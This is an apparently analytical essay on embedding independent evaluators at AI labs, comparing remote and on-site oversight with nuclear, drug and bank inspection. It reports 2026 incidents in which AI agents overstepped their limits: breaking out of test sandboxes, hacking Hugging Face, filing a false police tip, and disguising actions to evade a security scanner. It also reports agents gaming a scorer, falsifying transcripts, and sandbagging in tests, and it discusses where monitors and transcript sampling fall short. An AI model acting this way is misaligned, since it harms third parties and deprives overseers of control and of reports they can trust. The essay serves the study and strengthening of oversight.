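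### Complaints about access

Altman had promised access like an employee's, but critics quickly pointed out that the evaluators had less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

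Even when a conversation with employees is approved, Apollo cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This gives readers some warning, but it does much less to help an employee who wants to raise a concern without involving management. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants hear such concerns directly from workers.

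Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and that OpenAI had acted without being legally required to, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's September promise. He reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to interview people who are not on the approved list, and there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, argued that OpenAI was providing deep access to the tools and models that matter most for current safety claims.

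This defense has some merit. An evaluator studying one reinforcement learning run probably needs its transcripts more than every chat channel in the company, and giving new people broad access would add to the security risk. The defense is weaker when evaluators are trying to find problems nobody has thought to look for. Von Arx said that interviews help evaluators discover their blind spots, and restricting who can speak makes that less likely. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI accepted or declined, so its final report should give some evidence of how flexible OpenAI is.

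### Dates for the auditors

The September Accord contained no deadlines. On December 3, the White House published dates that the six companies had agreed with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, set up an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

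These commitments are still voluntary and set no date for auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before the auditor had looked at anything. The deadline probably matters most for Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, since Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators.

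In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, and testing and auditing. It would also set speed limits, both to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and to pace AI development more generally. Anthropic said it had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily. The company would benefit if its competitors had to accept the same burdens, but that does not make the proposal wrong. If only one lab admits outsiders, it bears a risk of leaks that its rivals avoid.

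### Who is independent of the labs

Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to be expert and independent. They should, for instance, hold no equity in the company. OpenAI offered to pay all its outside testers in 2025, but Transluce's pilot involves no payment. OpenAI does provide computing power, devices and a place to work. Taking no money from OpenAI removes an obvious conflict of interest, but somebody else must then cover the evaluators' salaries, and Transluce still needs OpenAI's goodwill for the larger assessment planned for early 2027.

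METR's social ties to the labs are another concern. It has disclosed that some staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the standards for accountants, who cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and that its authority meant little because Anthropic could take it away.

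METR's November review publicly questioned Anthropic's judgment on a central issue, which weakens the charge that METR would simply defend the company. But METR reached the same overall view of the risk as Anthropic, and so much of the evidence in the companion assessment is redacted that readers cannot easily tell whether a less friendly evaluator would have been harsher. The concern is harder to dismiss because METR admitted that relationships influenced its early-2026 study, which left out some unflattering claims but kept its main conclusions. A conflict of interest could have this effect without anyone being dishonest.

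OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. That makes Goodfire an odd choice as an independent evaluator of OpenAI, although OpenAI mainly describes it as helping OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz left readers to judge Goodfire's motives but thought the pilot looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Accenture may also find it harder than a nonprofit would to demonstrate independence, because it sells AI consulting to other businesses. If Hugging Face ever assessed OpenAI, the concern would be bias against the lab, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

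Experience with a lab also creates conflicts of interest. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert controls. That history should help its staff understand the evidence, but it may also make them reluctant to conclude that an approach they helped improve has failed. Bank regulators usually address such closeness by rotating examiners. Rotation would be difficult here because there are so few qualified groups, and METR is already working with both companies.

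Publishing evidence is a partial substitute. If other researchers can see the transcripts or measurements behind a conclusion, they can challenge an evaluator who is too friendly to the company. Cotra gave this as one argument for publishing, though she accepted that redactions would sometimes limit what could be published. Redactions hid most of the best evidence in METR's first assessment of Anthropic's automated research. A second evaluator with the same access, but no ties to METR, could check such a report without exposing the company's secrets.

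### Expertise and physical presence

The pilots show that enough people outside the labs have the skills to start this work. Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, METR had published an assessment of research inside the company, and its researchers had discussed the evidence with people who understood it. METR had spent the previous year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, and a government team without such experience would probably have taken longer.

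They also show how few outside evaluators are available. Six METR staff are working at Anthropic, and Apollo's team of six is the only one at OpenAI whose size has been announced. Having more people does not guarantee good supervision, as the OCC's much larger team at JPMorgan Chase showed, but six people cannot follow every project at a lab. OpenAI dealt with this by giving each group a different part of the problem. That suits the groups' specialties, but a risk that falls between two specialties might get no attention.

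Even skilled evaluators have been unsure how to interpret the evidence. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about them. A bank examiner, by contrast, can start from an agreed limit. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the Anthropic arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

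Nobody has yet shown that working on site made a difference. At Anthropic, the team got workspace and much deeper access at the same time, so the quick results could have come from either. METR had already learned a good deal from shared models and internal information in its earlier four-company study. A useful trial would give two evaluators the same files, messages and people to interview, and have only one work on site.

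Transluce expects working inside OpenAI's environment to give it information that outside testers have not generally had. But that access is a security choice by OpenAI, which provides the devices and controls what they can open. The company could give outsiders more or less of this material online without changing where anyone works.

OpenAI's rules also restrict informal contact with staff, which should be the main benefit of residence. Apollo's staff can be in the office, but if an employee approaches them, they must tell the company before having a serious conversation. No evaluator can read Slack. An off-site evaluator who can read the chat logs and choose whom to interview could probably learn more than an on-site evaluator who can do neither.

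### What a contract leaves out

In its November review, METR could report that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold, but it could not make the company act. OpenAI's evaluators could not make OpenAI act either if they found that a model was dangerous. They could raise the matter with executives, and Transluce could also raise it with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The committee is independent of the company's management but is part of OpenAI's governing structure.

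A statute could also send the full report to a government department and allow the department to act on it, as the FRONTIER Act would. A company could still redact trade secrets to keep them from competitors, but the department, which has an interest in public safety, would see them. The department would need staff able to understand the report, so the shortage of expertise would remain.

A statute could also guarantee the right of access. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Anthropic's arrangement is meant to be permanent, but it rests on the company's own unilateral commitment. Withdrawing that commitment would be embarrassing, which might be enough to deter a company that has built its reputation on safety. Embarrassment would be less likely to deter a company that expected the evaluators to find something more damaging.

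A law could also let employees speak to an evaluator in confidence, and punish a company for retaliating against them or deliberately misleading the evaluator. Private contracts can include some of these protections, but an employee is not normally a party to the contract and may be unable to enforce it.

Contracts do take less time than legislation. Anthropic's evaluators had started work within about five weeks of Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI signed its agreements about nine weeks after Altman's. The FRONTIER Act had been before Congress since July. The pilots also let companies and evaluators test rules on redactions and interviews before lawmakers write any into a statute, which would be harder to correct.

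Amodei hopes that good practices will spread because companies want to match whoever behaves best. Events in the autumn gave some support for this, since Altman made the same promise on the same day. But OpenAI then offered considerably less than Anthropic, and Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised only an auditor. If the narrower terms don't hurt OpenAI with customers, recruits or the government, Anthropic will have less reason to keep its own terms generous. A legal minimum would remove much of the pressure to narrow them, provided lawmakers required more than companies already find comfortable.

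## AI agent incidents in 2026 and who could have seen them

Outside evaluators moved into Anthropic and OpenAI after a summer in which both companies' AI agents had gone well beyond their instructions. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The companies later published many of the dates and described how they found out, so the incidents offer a rough test of the objection that an inspector at a lab would have nothing to look at. The behavior took place on servers in every case, but in some cases people in the office knew things that had not reached anyone who would act on them.

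### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test environment was meant to be sealed off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and that only a few employees used, caused most of the damage.

The trouble had started in training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents that could not finish their tasks began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service in May. By May 26, some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw both the notes and the forbidden access at about that time, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not understand why the notes mattered.

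On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in the hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test could continue, a decision reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. Responders then found that agents had given themselves administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, closed the routes they knew about and let testing resume on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. From July 11 to July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code.

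Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent system had attacked it. It did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), although it later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. On July 17, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another security alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to discover on July 20 that their own models were responsible. They told Hugging Face at once and the public on July 21. The discovery came nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after the first sighting by OpenAI's staff.

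An official with access to OpenAI's logs could have found the warning signs by June 27. OpenAI's responders had the same records and knew the systems better, but they let the test continue. To change the outcome, the official would have needed to disagree with them and have the power to stop the test. Knowing about the May sighting might have given the official a reason to disagree. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A rule like that would probably have stopped the June test, because the responders had confirmed that something was wrong.

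Without access to the logs, a resident would have learned of the notes or the alert only if somebody mentioned them, and the people who knew of them did not seem to think they were important. A resident keeping weekday office hours would also have been away for the June alert, the crash and the start of the break-in, which happened on three Saturdays, according to OpenAI's report.

Someone reading the logs remotely would have had the same chance of noticing the problem as a resident reading them on site, and software would have had a better chance than either. OpenAI already used a monitor that read models' written reasoning, but mostly on internal coding work. It says the version it now runs would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI built this version knowing what had happened, but it is plausible, since the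 agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. A test before release would not have helped, as Apollo Research argued, and OpenAI was not going to release this model anyway.

### What METR could learn afterwards

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigate on its premises for six days over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts. They could not read all this material, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

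METR's view of the motive differed somewhat from OpenAI's, which emphasized the search for solutions. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

Agents had tried to alter their own transcripts, and METR estimated that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained small falsified passages. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, because a model might be able to alter its transcripts, an overseer should also check records that are harder for it to reach, such as network traffic or the logs of the company under attack.

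OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The investigation left out the May events, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of its investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning. METR stood by its conclusions but said that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it had kept in mind that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

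### A model OpenAI took away from its staff

In July, OpenAI also described trouble with a model that its employees had been using for long, open-ended tasks, including work that disproved a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that the failures appeared during a limited, monitored rollout inside the company. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way past it. It once posted results to a public website after OpenAI had told it to report them only on the company's Slack. Another time, it tried to get private solutions to the problem it was working on and disguised the attempt so that a security scanner would not block it.

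OpenAI cut off access and built new tests based on these failures. It also changed the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because actions that look harmless one at a time can add up to something OpenAI would have forbidden. Then it restored access for limited use. The public first heard about this after the model had been back in use for several weeks. Tarre's report gives no dates for the failures or the pause, so we can't tell how quickly OpenAI noticed.

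Being in the building would have helped an official most in this incident, even without a login. The people using the model were employees, and in the scanner case the model told the user what it was doing. An official who had lunch with those employees might well have heard about it, and would almost certainly have heard when a research tool they relied on disappeared. The government could then have known weeks before the public. A rule requiring a lab to report within a day that it had withdrawn a model for safety reasons would have achieved much the same thing, if the lab obeyed it.

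Someone reading the session logs, on site or elsewhere, could have learned more, including how the model had disguised its attempt. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed the behavior, and the company concluded that deployment reveals problems that testing does not. This conclusion serves OpenAI's interests, because the company favors releasing models in stages. But OpenAI was also admitting that its tests were inadequate, which means that the model's first realistic trial took place on systems connected to the outside world.

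### The false police tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had the tip form. The police did not know until Anthropic notified them on October 7. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed it had gone no further. The public learned of it two days later.

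Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false tip, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. It found the tip while reviewing old transcripts, a search that began in July with cybersecurity tests and then widened to other runs in which Claude could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds, including accessing restricted data and submitting sensitive forms. Some cases involved the websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, briefed the White House, notified the agencies and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring worked.

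No employee appears to have known about the tip at the time, so an official with only a desk and staff to talk to would have learned nothing. The evidence was in a transcript at Anthropic and a database in Philadelphia. An official with access to the transcripts could have found it from either city, but only by using software to search for forms submitted to real websites. On July 18, nobody had a particular reason to run that search. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so the time for pre-release testing had long passed. The form was also easy to fill in, and a test for dangerous abilities would not have covered it.

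*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had checked or how often the behavior occurred. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the false tip was a rare accident or the most embarrassing example of common behavior.

### Incidents in outside testers' environments

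Several of the year's more serious incidents happened outside any lab's offices or its own test systems. The three break-ins that Anthropic found after OpenAI's announcement, and a fourth it found in August, all happened during cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, SecurityWeek reported, 15 outside parties installed harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had published.

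Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had overlooked some transcripts, so it missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as severe.

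OpenAI had a similar experience with Irregular, a security firm that tests its models. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular exercise because the exercise's fictional target happened to share its name. Irregular told OpenAI about the break-in on July 29 and mentioned related incidents with other labs' models in the same environment.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, also had an incident during an exercise that started on July 25. It had deliberately given agents internet access but had not told them clearly how they could use it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs. An OpenAI model was responsible for two other events. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data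 transfers on July 28, and AISI contained the activity in about an hour.

| Incident | Where | When it began | Who noticed | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's test environment | July 11 | Hugging Face by July 16; OpenAI on July 20 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| OpenAI's withdrawn model | OpenAI's internal systems | No date published | OpenAI, in a monitored rollout | July, weeks after the model's return |
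| False police tip | Anthropic's own run | July 18 | Anthropic, from transcripts, over two months later | Police on October 7; public on October 9 |
| Four break-ins by Claude models | An outside partner's tests | The earliest in January | Anthropic, from transcripts, in July and August | July 30 and September 9 |
| Website break-in by OpenAI models | Irregular's tests | No date published | Irregular | OpenAI on July 29; public on August 4 |
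| Unauthorized actions in a British test | AISI's tests | July 25 | AISI, from network monitoring, on July 28 | OpenAI on August 3; public on August 4 |

AISI's three-day delay was by far the shortest among the incidents with published dates, because AISI was monitoring the network while the test ran. Since AISI is a government body, this is slight evidence against the idea that officials lack the skill. But AISI had also set up the test that went wrong, and it took six days to tell OpenAI.

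An official at Anthropic's headquarters would not have seen the partner's faulty setup, but Anthropic had access to the transcripts. An official who could read them could have found the break-ins without knowing where the tests had run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The company watched some risky tests as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has since asked outside testers to verify before each test that the environment is sealed and to monitor runs in real time.

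### Questions Anthropic left open

In August, Greg Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, asked Anthropic about the break-ins it had disclosed. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions. He had asked how many times in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its permitted environment, and whether the company had told anyone. He said Anthropic had also not fully explained which tests its search covered, whether anyone had warned it beforehand, or when staff must report an incident to leadership and the government.

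The wider search that Anthropic published a week later partly answered the question about other break-ins. Neither it nor the October report showed how often models stepped outside their limits in less serious ways.

Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-ins, because nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. The objection is fair, but publishing raw logs of successful attacks could help other attackers. A single member of Congress can only ask for the logs, while an official with a legal right to see them could check the claim without making them public.

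METR has asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let outsiders investigate the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Casar could have got his number from a common register, but the register would depend on the companies noticing the incidents.

### What staff knew that the records did not show

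Records were the only practical way to find out what the agents had done. No employee had watched 1,200 agents exchange messages, and nobody could have remembered which of several hundred million runs touched the internet. Talking to employees was more useful for interpreting the records and learning why people had not acted on them.

The agents METR investigated assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and much of their scheming followed from that assumption. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check. An investigator with only the transcripts could easily have made the same mistake. METR also initially mistook a name that one agent had given itself for a phase of a project, and corrected this only on its third visit. One visit was partly to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data. A video call might have worked as well, though OpenAI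 was also sharing models' raw reasoning, which is safer to show on site.

Staff would also have been the best source on the missed warnings at OpenAI. One team saw the notes in May, and other people handled the June alert. An official who regularly asked several teams what had surprised them, as bank supervisors do, might have connected the two before the leaders did. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. A log can show that a reviewer closed a warning, but an overseer would probably have to ask the reviewer whether the cause was haste, a badly designed alert or pressure to keep training on schedule.

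An outsider can sometimes help uncover an incident just by asking for records. Anthropic discovered the January break-in while gathering transcripts to send to METR, which had no team in the company's offices at the time.

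## One training run, watched remotely and watched on site

The overseers in the 2026 incidents were examining something that had already gone wrong. It is harder to oversee a training run in which nobody suspects anything yet. In a hypothetical run, a lab trains a new model for 100 days on 100,000 rented chips, in a data center two states away from its headquarters. Pre-training takes the first 60 days. Reinforcement learning takes the other 40 and produces 10 million transcripts. If each chip averages 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, the run uses almost 9 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶.

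Two officials oversee this run. One works in a government office and has a read-only feed of the lab's records. The other has the same feed and a desk at the lab's headquarters, so anything extra he learns comes from being there. The feed carries the run's telemetry (the data it produces about itself), test results, approvals and staff messages.

### What each record would show

The software that assigns work to the chips records every job, including who started it, how many chips it used and when it stopped. With 100,000 chips available all day, the lab has 2.4 million chip-hours to account for. If the listed jobs add up to only 2.1 million, then the equivalent of 12,500 chips sat idle, broke down or did something the feed doesn't cover, and either official can ask which. Job records are therefore good for finding a large project that nobody has mentioned, but much worse for learning what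 a job is for, because an employee writes the label. The lab could also leave a whole data center out of the feed, and neither official would notice from headquarters or from Washington. To catch that, they would need the cloud companies' own bills or some way of monitoring the chips directly.

A progress curve tracks one number over time. In pre-training, that is usually the model's prediction error, which should fall fairly smoothly. In reinforcement learning, it is the average score on the training tasks. Both officials could see whether the run was on schedule, had crashed or had gone back to an earlier checkpoint. They could not see whether the model was becoming dangerous, because nobody knows how to infer abilities such as hacking from prediction error. A rising score can also mislead. In 2025, OpenAI described a run in which a model found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all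 its training environments. The cheating showed up as two large spikes on a chart that OpenAI could draw only because another model was reading the transcripts. On a chart of scores alone, it might have looked as if the model was getting better at the tasks. Engineers follow many such curves, and the lab would choose which ones to send.

Whenever the lab saves a checkpoint, software can calculate its fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Officials can keep the fingerprints without holding the model. If the lab tests one checkpoint and then gives staff another, the fingerprints won't match.

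That matters because a model's behavior can change a lot between checkpoints. In a March 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI compared a late training checkpoint of its o3 model with the version it deployed. In a test that put the model under pressure to falsify a log, the late checkpoint misbehaved 95.2 percent of the time and the deployed model 0.7 percent. In another test, where the model learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences for it, the late checkpoint underperformed on purpose 1.7 percent of the time and the deployed model 10.8 percent. Testing only one version would have given a poor picture of the other. But a fingerprint doesn't show how a model behaves, and if the lab never lists a checkpoint, the officials won't know to ask for its fingerprint.

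The training tasks and the programs that grade them show what the lab is rewarding the model for, and they can also reveal mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of the models' chains of thought (CoT), meaning their written reasoning, to the program that calculated their rewards. The error affected three Claude models before anyone noticed. Overseers rely on this reasoning to see what a model is doing, but a model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that scores well instead. Because the error was in how staff had set up the training, an official could have found it with a fairly simple automatic check, provided the feed included the graders' settings and somebody had thought of the check. Anthropic's own engineers missed the error even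 though they had those settings.

The officials would learn less about the lab's motives from the tasks, for the same reason that reviewing TikTok's code could not settle why it promoted a video. Labs would also want to trim this part of the feed more than most other parts, because a competitor could learn a lot from the tasks and graders.

Evaluation results show how a checkpoint scored on the tests the lab ran, but the official has to work out what the lab didn't test. The scores are also harder to trust if the model recognizes that it is being tested. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, even though OpenAI wasn't training it on such tests. A lab could also run a test several times and report only the best result. But every run uses chips, so an official could compare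 the reported results with the job records and ask about any unreported runs.

Approval records show who allowed the run to start, who let it continue after a problem and who released the model to staff. An official could spot a signature that came after the event or from someone without the authority to give it. The records would not show how carefully the signer had looked, or what a doubtful colleague said before the vote. The resident could attend the meeting, and the remote official could too if the lab held it by video and invited her.

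Staff messages might be the most useful of these records, because engineers often discuss a strange result among themselves before anyone writes a report about it. They are also the easiest to leave out, because the lab could exclude private channels or conversations with its lawyers, sometimes for good reasons, and employees could talk in person instead. Employees might also write less once they knew officials were reading, as Leicht predicted of shared chat channels.

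### Reading 10 million transcripts

The transcripts contain the most direct evidence of what the model did, but there are far too many to read. Suppose the model does something alarming, such as trying to get around a restriction, in a share *p* of them, and an official reads *n* transcripts chosen at random. Each one is free of the behavior with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that she sees at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

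If the behavior appears in 1 in 10,000 transcripts, she needs about 30,000 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Reading them at three minutes each takes 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. For a behavior ten times rarer, she would need ten times as many transcripts.

Three minutes is also optimistic. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 transcripts of AI agents attempting cybersecurity tasks, many of them more than 10,000 words long. Reading a 10,000-word transcript at 250 words a minute takes 40 minutes, so one person would need about ten years to read 30,000 of them.

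Rates this low do occur. OpenAI sampled its staff's conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and looked for cases where the model was reasoning about how it was being graded or monitored. Software flagged possible cases, and people checked them and confirmed about 0.01 percent of the sample, or 1 in 10,000. Such reasoning is not harmful in itself, but if the model in the hypothetical run tried to escape its test environment at the same rate, it would make 1,000 attempts.

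The official also has the whole run to find a single case in this calculation. If she spread the 30,000 transcripts evenly over the 40 days of reinforcement learning, she would read 750 a day, and her chance of catching the behavior on any given day would be about 7 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it on the day it started, she would need to get through 30,000 transcripts that day, which would take about 190 people reading for eight hours.

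So software has to do most of the reading. OpenAI's system has monitored tens of millions of records of internal coding work over five months, according to IT Brief Australia. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, which reviewers can easily handle. The system also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and others they had not. These results are encouraging, but they can't show how many cases both the software and the employees missed.

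*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested language models as monitors of other models' work and found them substantially less reliable at identifying misbehavior than realistic use would require. It also cites earlier findings that these monitors can be oversensitive and that their judgments depend heavily on which model is used.

Even a mediocre monitor would help, though. If it read all 10 million transcripts, caught half of the 1,000 real cases and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the rest, it would produce about 500 real alerts and 10,000 false ones. Checking them all at three minutes each would take 525 hours, so two or three officials could keep up during the 40 days. They would find about 500 cases, while the official who read 30,000 random transcripts by hand would expect to find three. The cases the monitor misses may all be of one kind, so officials would still want to read a small random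 sample themselves and run a second monitor built on a different model.

Knowing the training tasks can greatly reduce how many transcripts the official has to read. Suppose the behavior occurs in only one type of task, which makes up 1 percent of the transcripts, and appears in 1 in 100 of those. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but reading 300 random transcripts from that type of task would give her a 95 percent chance of seeing it. She would have to guess the right type, and an engineer who worked on the tasks could probably guess better than she could.

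This assumes that the log is complete and the sample is random. If the transcripts that contain the behavior are missing, because somebody withheld them or a system never saved them, then *p* is zero in the rest and the official could read a million without finding anything. Honest companies make such mistakes, as Anthropic did in its July search. An official should therefore get a numbered list of every transcript and choose her own random sample from it, because a sample chosen by the lab would be much weaker evidence. She could also compare the length of the list with the amount of computing in the job records, though neither check would reveal a transcript that the model itself had edited.

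### Remote inspection during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic forced regulators to try something like this comparison. In April 2020, the NRC told its resident inspectors to visit their plants only once every three days. Many plant owners gave them laptops or secure connections to use the plant's network from home. *Final Report for the Follow-On Review of the Lessons Learned, Best Practices* (Franke, 2022) reports an NRC working group's finding that residents responded much better to sudden changes in a reactor, because they could read the plant's data without driving there first. Video meetings also drew more of the plant's staff.

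Even so, the working group found broad agreement, inside and outside the NRC, that in-person inspection was the most effective method for most of the agency's work. Regional teams, which normally spent a week or two at a plant, often ran past their schedule when they worked partly from a distance, because they had to wait for documents and answers. One foreign regulator told the group that its remote inspections had gone well, but people there felt this was because its inspectors already knew the plants and the people. Another preferred to have some inspectors at the plant while colleagues read documents in the office, so that those on site could immediately check anything the readers doubted.

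The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) found that the agency had adapted successfully and completed most of its routine inspections in 2020. But it listed 19 plants where inspectors had left at least one procedure unfinished. Most of the unfinished procedures involved refueling shutdowns, and an inspector who missed a shutdown could not make it up later that year. The auditors could not tell whether inspecting remotely had changed what inspectors found. Some outsiders worried that less time on site meant fewer chance observations and fewer opportunities for plant staff to raise concerns. The NRC did not return to its full inspection program until May 11, 2023, according to its guidance page for inspectors.

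The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects drug factories, had more trouble. It did not complete more than 1,000 inspections planned for fiscal 2020, GAO told Congress. Instead, it asked companies for their records and in some cases toured factories by live video. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) counted nearly 600 reviews in fiscal 2021 in which the FDA used records to get information that an inspection would normally provide. Some investigators said that companies sent the wrong records or too many to get through easily, while companies complained that the requests were unclear. Apart from travel, a remote assessment took about as long as an inspection.

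The FDA used live video only nine times in three years. The company controlled the camera, so investigators could not be sure they were seeing everything. The FDA also had no power to make a company take part, so it could act against a company that refused to let a visiting investigator photograph a machine, but not against one that refused to point the camera at it. All ten current and former investigators whom GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person except in limited circumstances, such as a drug application from a factory with a good record. Six of the seven foreign regulators that GAO consulted also tried live video, and all six cut back when travel resumed. Two of the seven missed seeing the body language of nervous staff.

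Remote requests worked better when the FDA had one specific question. After it found toxic methanol in some hand sanitizers, it sent manufacturers about 700 requests for records to see whether they were testing for contamination. When companies did not answer such requests, or answered them badly, it issued warnings and told its border staff they could hold the products.

Inspectors consistently preferred to inspect in person, but the evidence is mostly their opinions, not a count of the problems they found each way. They preferred it partly because they could look at machines, which would not matter for a training run. The trouble they had with records would still matter, since FDA investigators depended on what companies chose to send and NRC teams lost time waiting for it. Like the studies of closed bank-examiner offices, these reviews cannot separate the effect of distance from everything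 else that changed at the same time.

The law also favored on-site inspection, because federal rules required plant owners to open their sites and records to the NRC but not to connect inspectors to their networks. The network access that residents praised was therefore voluntary, and plant owners opposed putting terminals for their systems in the NRC's regional offices. A law for AI labs could guarantee the remote feed and let officials, instead of the lab, run the searches.

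### What a desk would add

Suppose the model's average score jumps overnight on day 70 of the hypothetical run, and both officials see it. The remote official sends a question to the lab's liaison, who asks the engineers and replies the next afternoon that they have fixed a problem with a grader. The resident walks over to the engineer who was on duty and hears the same explanation, but also learns that two people wanted to pause the run until they knew how long the grader had been broken. The remote official might have found that disagreement in the staff messages, if anyone had written it down and the lab had given her access to that channel. She could also have called the engineer herself, if the rules let her contact staff directly.

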